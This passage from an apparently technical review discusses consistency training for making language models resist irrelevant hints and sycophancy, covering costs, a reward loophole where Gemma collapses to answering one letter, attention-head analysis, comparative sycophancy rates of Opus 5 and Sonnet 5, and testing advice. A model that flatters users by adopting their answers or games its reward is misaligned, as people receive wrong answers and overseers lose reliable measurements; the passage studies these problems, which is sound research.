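Rate matching needs few questions but a lot of compute. It used 64 questions with two prompts each, and 128 responses per prompt, for a total of 16,384 responses. BCT used 2,048 stored answers and 2,048 ordinary requests.

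The reward also has a loophole, because a model that always gives the same letter has perfectly matched rates. This probably explains why Gemma came to prefer answer D in Gupta and colleagues' tests, where it collapsed to a single letter at several learning rates. Imran and colleagues describe an optional extra reward that keeps the clean rates near their starting values, though they didn't need it in their own experiments. With this extra reward, Gemma gave its most common letter only 30% of the time.

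All these methods seem to weaken a hint's influence without removing the mechanism behind it. Gupta and colleagues identified a few attention heads that carry hints to the answer. After each kind of training, they reset those heads to their values on the clean prompt. This corrected 60% to 91% of the remaining errors caused by hints, while resetting random heads in the same layers corrected at most 12%.

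### Ignoring information that matters

A model can also learn to ignore too much. If the training data labels all added text as a wrapper, a legitimate correction, such as the remark that oil floats on water, looks much like an irrelevant opinion. Irpan and colleagues list this as a risk, though they found little loss of instruction following in tests that they say were not exhaustive.

Tests must include correct hints to reveal the problem, as those of Gupta and colleagues do. They proposed calling a defence selective if correct hints lose at most half as much influence as wrong ones. None of the four kinds of consistency training they tested came close. With hints in several positions, correct hints usually lost 1.1 to 1.4 times as much influence as wrong ones.

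They cite similar evidence from Tang and Khanna, who trained two larger reasoning models, of 32 billion parameters, towards a target equivalent to BCT's. The models became less likely to agree with users who were right.

Another test varies who makes the suggestion. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) compares how often models adopt an answer from a user and from an outside source described as reliable. It includes questions that the model first got wrong, where changing its answer would help. Anthropic's Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time, compared with 78% for Sonnet 5, but it also followed the reliable source much less often (27%, compared with 98%). A test of sycophancy alone would have shown only Opus 5's advantage. These models had not gone through a consistency-training experiment, so the result shows why the test is needed but not how consistency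 training affects these rates.

Training can reward good judgement directly. Gupta and colleagues describe a project that gave the model hints that were right half the time and rewarded it for correct answers. The resulting models still did well when the hint was right. However, this method requires knowing the correct answers during training.

### Consistency training as a later step

Irpan and colleagues say that consistency training makes existing good behaviour more robust but teaches no new good behaviour. Its defenders can therefore reply that a developer should first use other training to teach the model what to do, then use consistency training to make it do so under pressure. The near-zero change in sycophancy on instruction-tuned Llama supports this order.

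The reply is reasonable, but the developer still has to establish that the behaviour is good enough to spread. An audit can start with a random sample of the clean prompts intended for training. People can judge the model's responses or check them against a trusted answer key. If 300 responses contain no faults, the true fault rate is probably below 1%. If they contain many, Africa and Mani advise correcting stable faults such as sycophancy by other means before training for consistency.

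A small labelled test set is still necessary after training. It should include wrong hints, correct hints, real corrections and harmless requests that look harmful, and none of its labels need to enter the training data. Africa and Mani recommend testing again whenever the model's size changes, because the effect on reward hacking reversed at 70 billion parameters. The tests should also be repeated after later fine-tuning, because in Gupta and colleagues' experiments, 125 steps of training on ordinary instructions made every model follow hints more often, including the original model.

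The tests also have to measure the added text's effect on the answer separately from what the model says about the text. A developer can sample many responses with and without the text, then record how often the answer changes and how often the model mentions the text. With 128 responses, the margin of error on each rate is at most about 9 percentage points.

Small technical choices can distort these measurements. Gupta and colleagues found that on up to a fifth of prompts, the first token a model predicted disagreed with the answer it then wrote, so a test should read the whole response. They had trained small sets of added weights, and merging these into the main model changed the results beyond their set tolerance for 48 of 51 trained models. A developer should therefore test the exact version users will get.
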